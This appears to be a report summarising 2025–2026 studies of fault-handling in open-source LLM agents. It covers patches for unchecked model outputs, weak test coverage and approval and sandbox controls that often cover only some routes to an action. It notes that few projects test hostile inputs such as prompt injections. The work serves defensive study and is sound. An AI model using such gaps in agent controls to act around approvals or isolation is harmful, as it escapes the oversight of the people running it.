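CodeWhale failed in only one of ten attempts. In that attempt, the model refused the request, but the program treated two fragments of the model's explanation as code and ran them.

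The 22 faults that did not trigger are only weak evidence of safety. In 15 cases, the model refused to produce the bad value or its provider's safety layer blocked it, so a different model might have produced it. In three, the model didn't make the mistake, and the researchers couldn't complete the tests for the other four.

### What the fixes achieved

For each of the 38 triggered faults, Weng and colleagues wrote the smallest patch that would enforce the missing condition. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. They stopped the original failure in all 38 cases and a variant of it in 35, but fully fixed only 23 of the faults.

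The other 15 stayed partly open for several reasons:

- Some conditions require a judgment about meaning, which a fixed pattern in code can't make.
- Some programs lack a hard boundary around the code they run. Voyager, for example, runs model-written code inside its own process, where a patch can restrict it but not fully isolate it.
- Some faults need new infrastructure that a patch can't supply.
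- In three cases, the remaining risk was outside the missing condition or was one that the developers had accepted on purpose.

The existing software tests could run offline for 19 of the 38 patched faults, and they passed for all 19. For the other 19, there is less evidence that the patch preserved normal behaviour.

Weng and colleagues also tested three fixes that only labelled untrusted text in the prompt. One removed the problem and another made no difference. The effect of the third couldn't be measured because the prompt hadn't caused a failure even without the label.

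### Maintainers' responses and other surveys

Weng and colleagues reported all 38 faults privately to the programs' maintainers, with the patches, but their paper doesn't include any replies. Maintainers' responses to similar bugs suggest that they take such reports seriously. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-source agents, including six that Weng and colleagues had examined, and found 88 previously unknown bugs. Maintainers confirmed 69 of them. Another 11 were in Roo Code, which had been archived and accepted no new reports.

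Browser Use removes passwords and other secrets from its saved history, but in one confirmed bug, its check missed any secret in a list inside another list. The developers have since fixed the bug.

Xiong and colleagues mainly studied how well developers test the code that handles model outputs. On average, existing tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of the faults that the researchers inserted. Results varied widely between programs, with Kimi Code's tests catching 71% of the faults and RD-Agent's catching under 4%.

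In a sample of 700 decision points in this code, 47% tested only whether a value was present or had the right shape, and 4% enforced a policy. Existing tests never ran the code at half of the 700 points. The sample supports Weng and colleagues' finding that programs check form more than meaning, but it doesn't show which further checks the programs need.

Knowing the contracts also makes bugs easier to find. Xiong and colleagues' language-model test generator detected 43 of 250 past bugs when it had guidance and code describing what the program's parts expect from each other, compared with 15 without that information.

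A larger survey, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), also found that agents often have controls but don't apply them everywhere. It reviewed 157 open-source agents. Of the 148 whose model can run commands, 137 had some form of approval or authorization and 103 had a sandbox or similar isolation. But a control on one route to an action often didn't cover other routes to it. Only 8 of the 157 projects had tests with hostile inputs such as prompt injections. The survey counted the controls visible in each project and did not test whether they work.

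Many programs don't request structured data where they need it. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, ran an automatic scanner on 692 projects and found that 43.6% had at least one place where a model returned free text although later code expected a fixed structure. They checked 30 of these warnings by hand, and 26 were correct. The scanner reads one file at a time, so it can raise a false alarm when the check is in another file.

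These studies cover open-source code, and companies may work differently. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that 74% relied on people to check their agents' outputs, 52% on a language model as judge and 42% on fixed rules. Many combined methods. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that the survey covered 306 practitioners and that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. A human reviewer can catch a wrong refund that satisfies every rule in the code, but human review is harder to sustain as agents take on longer tasks.

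Of 27 AI product companies surveyed for *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark based on real business tasks, seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products. Without such criteria, a developer has little basis for writing a postcondition.
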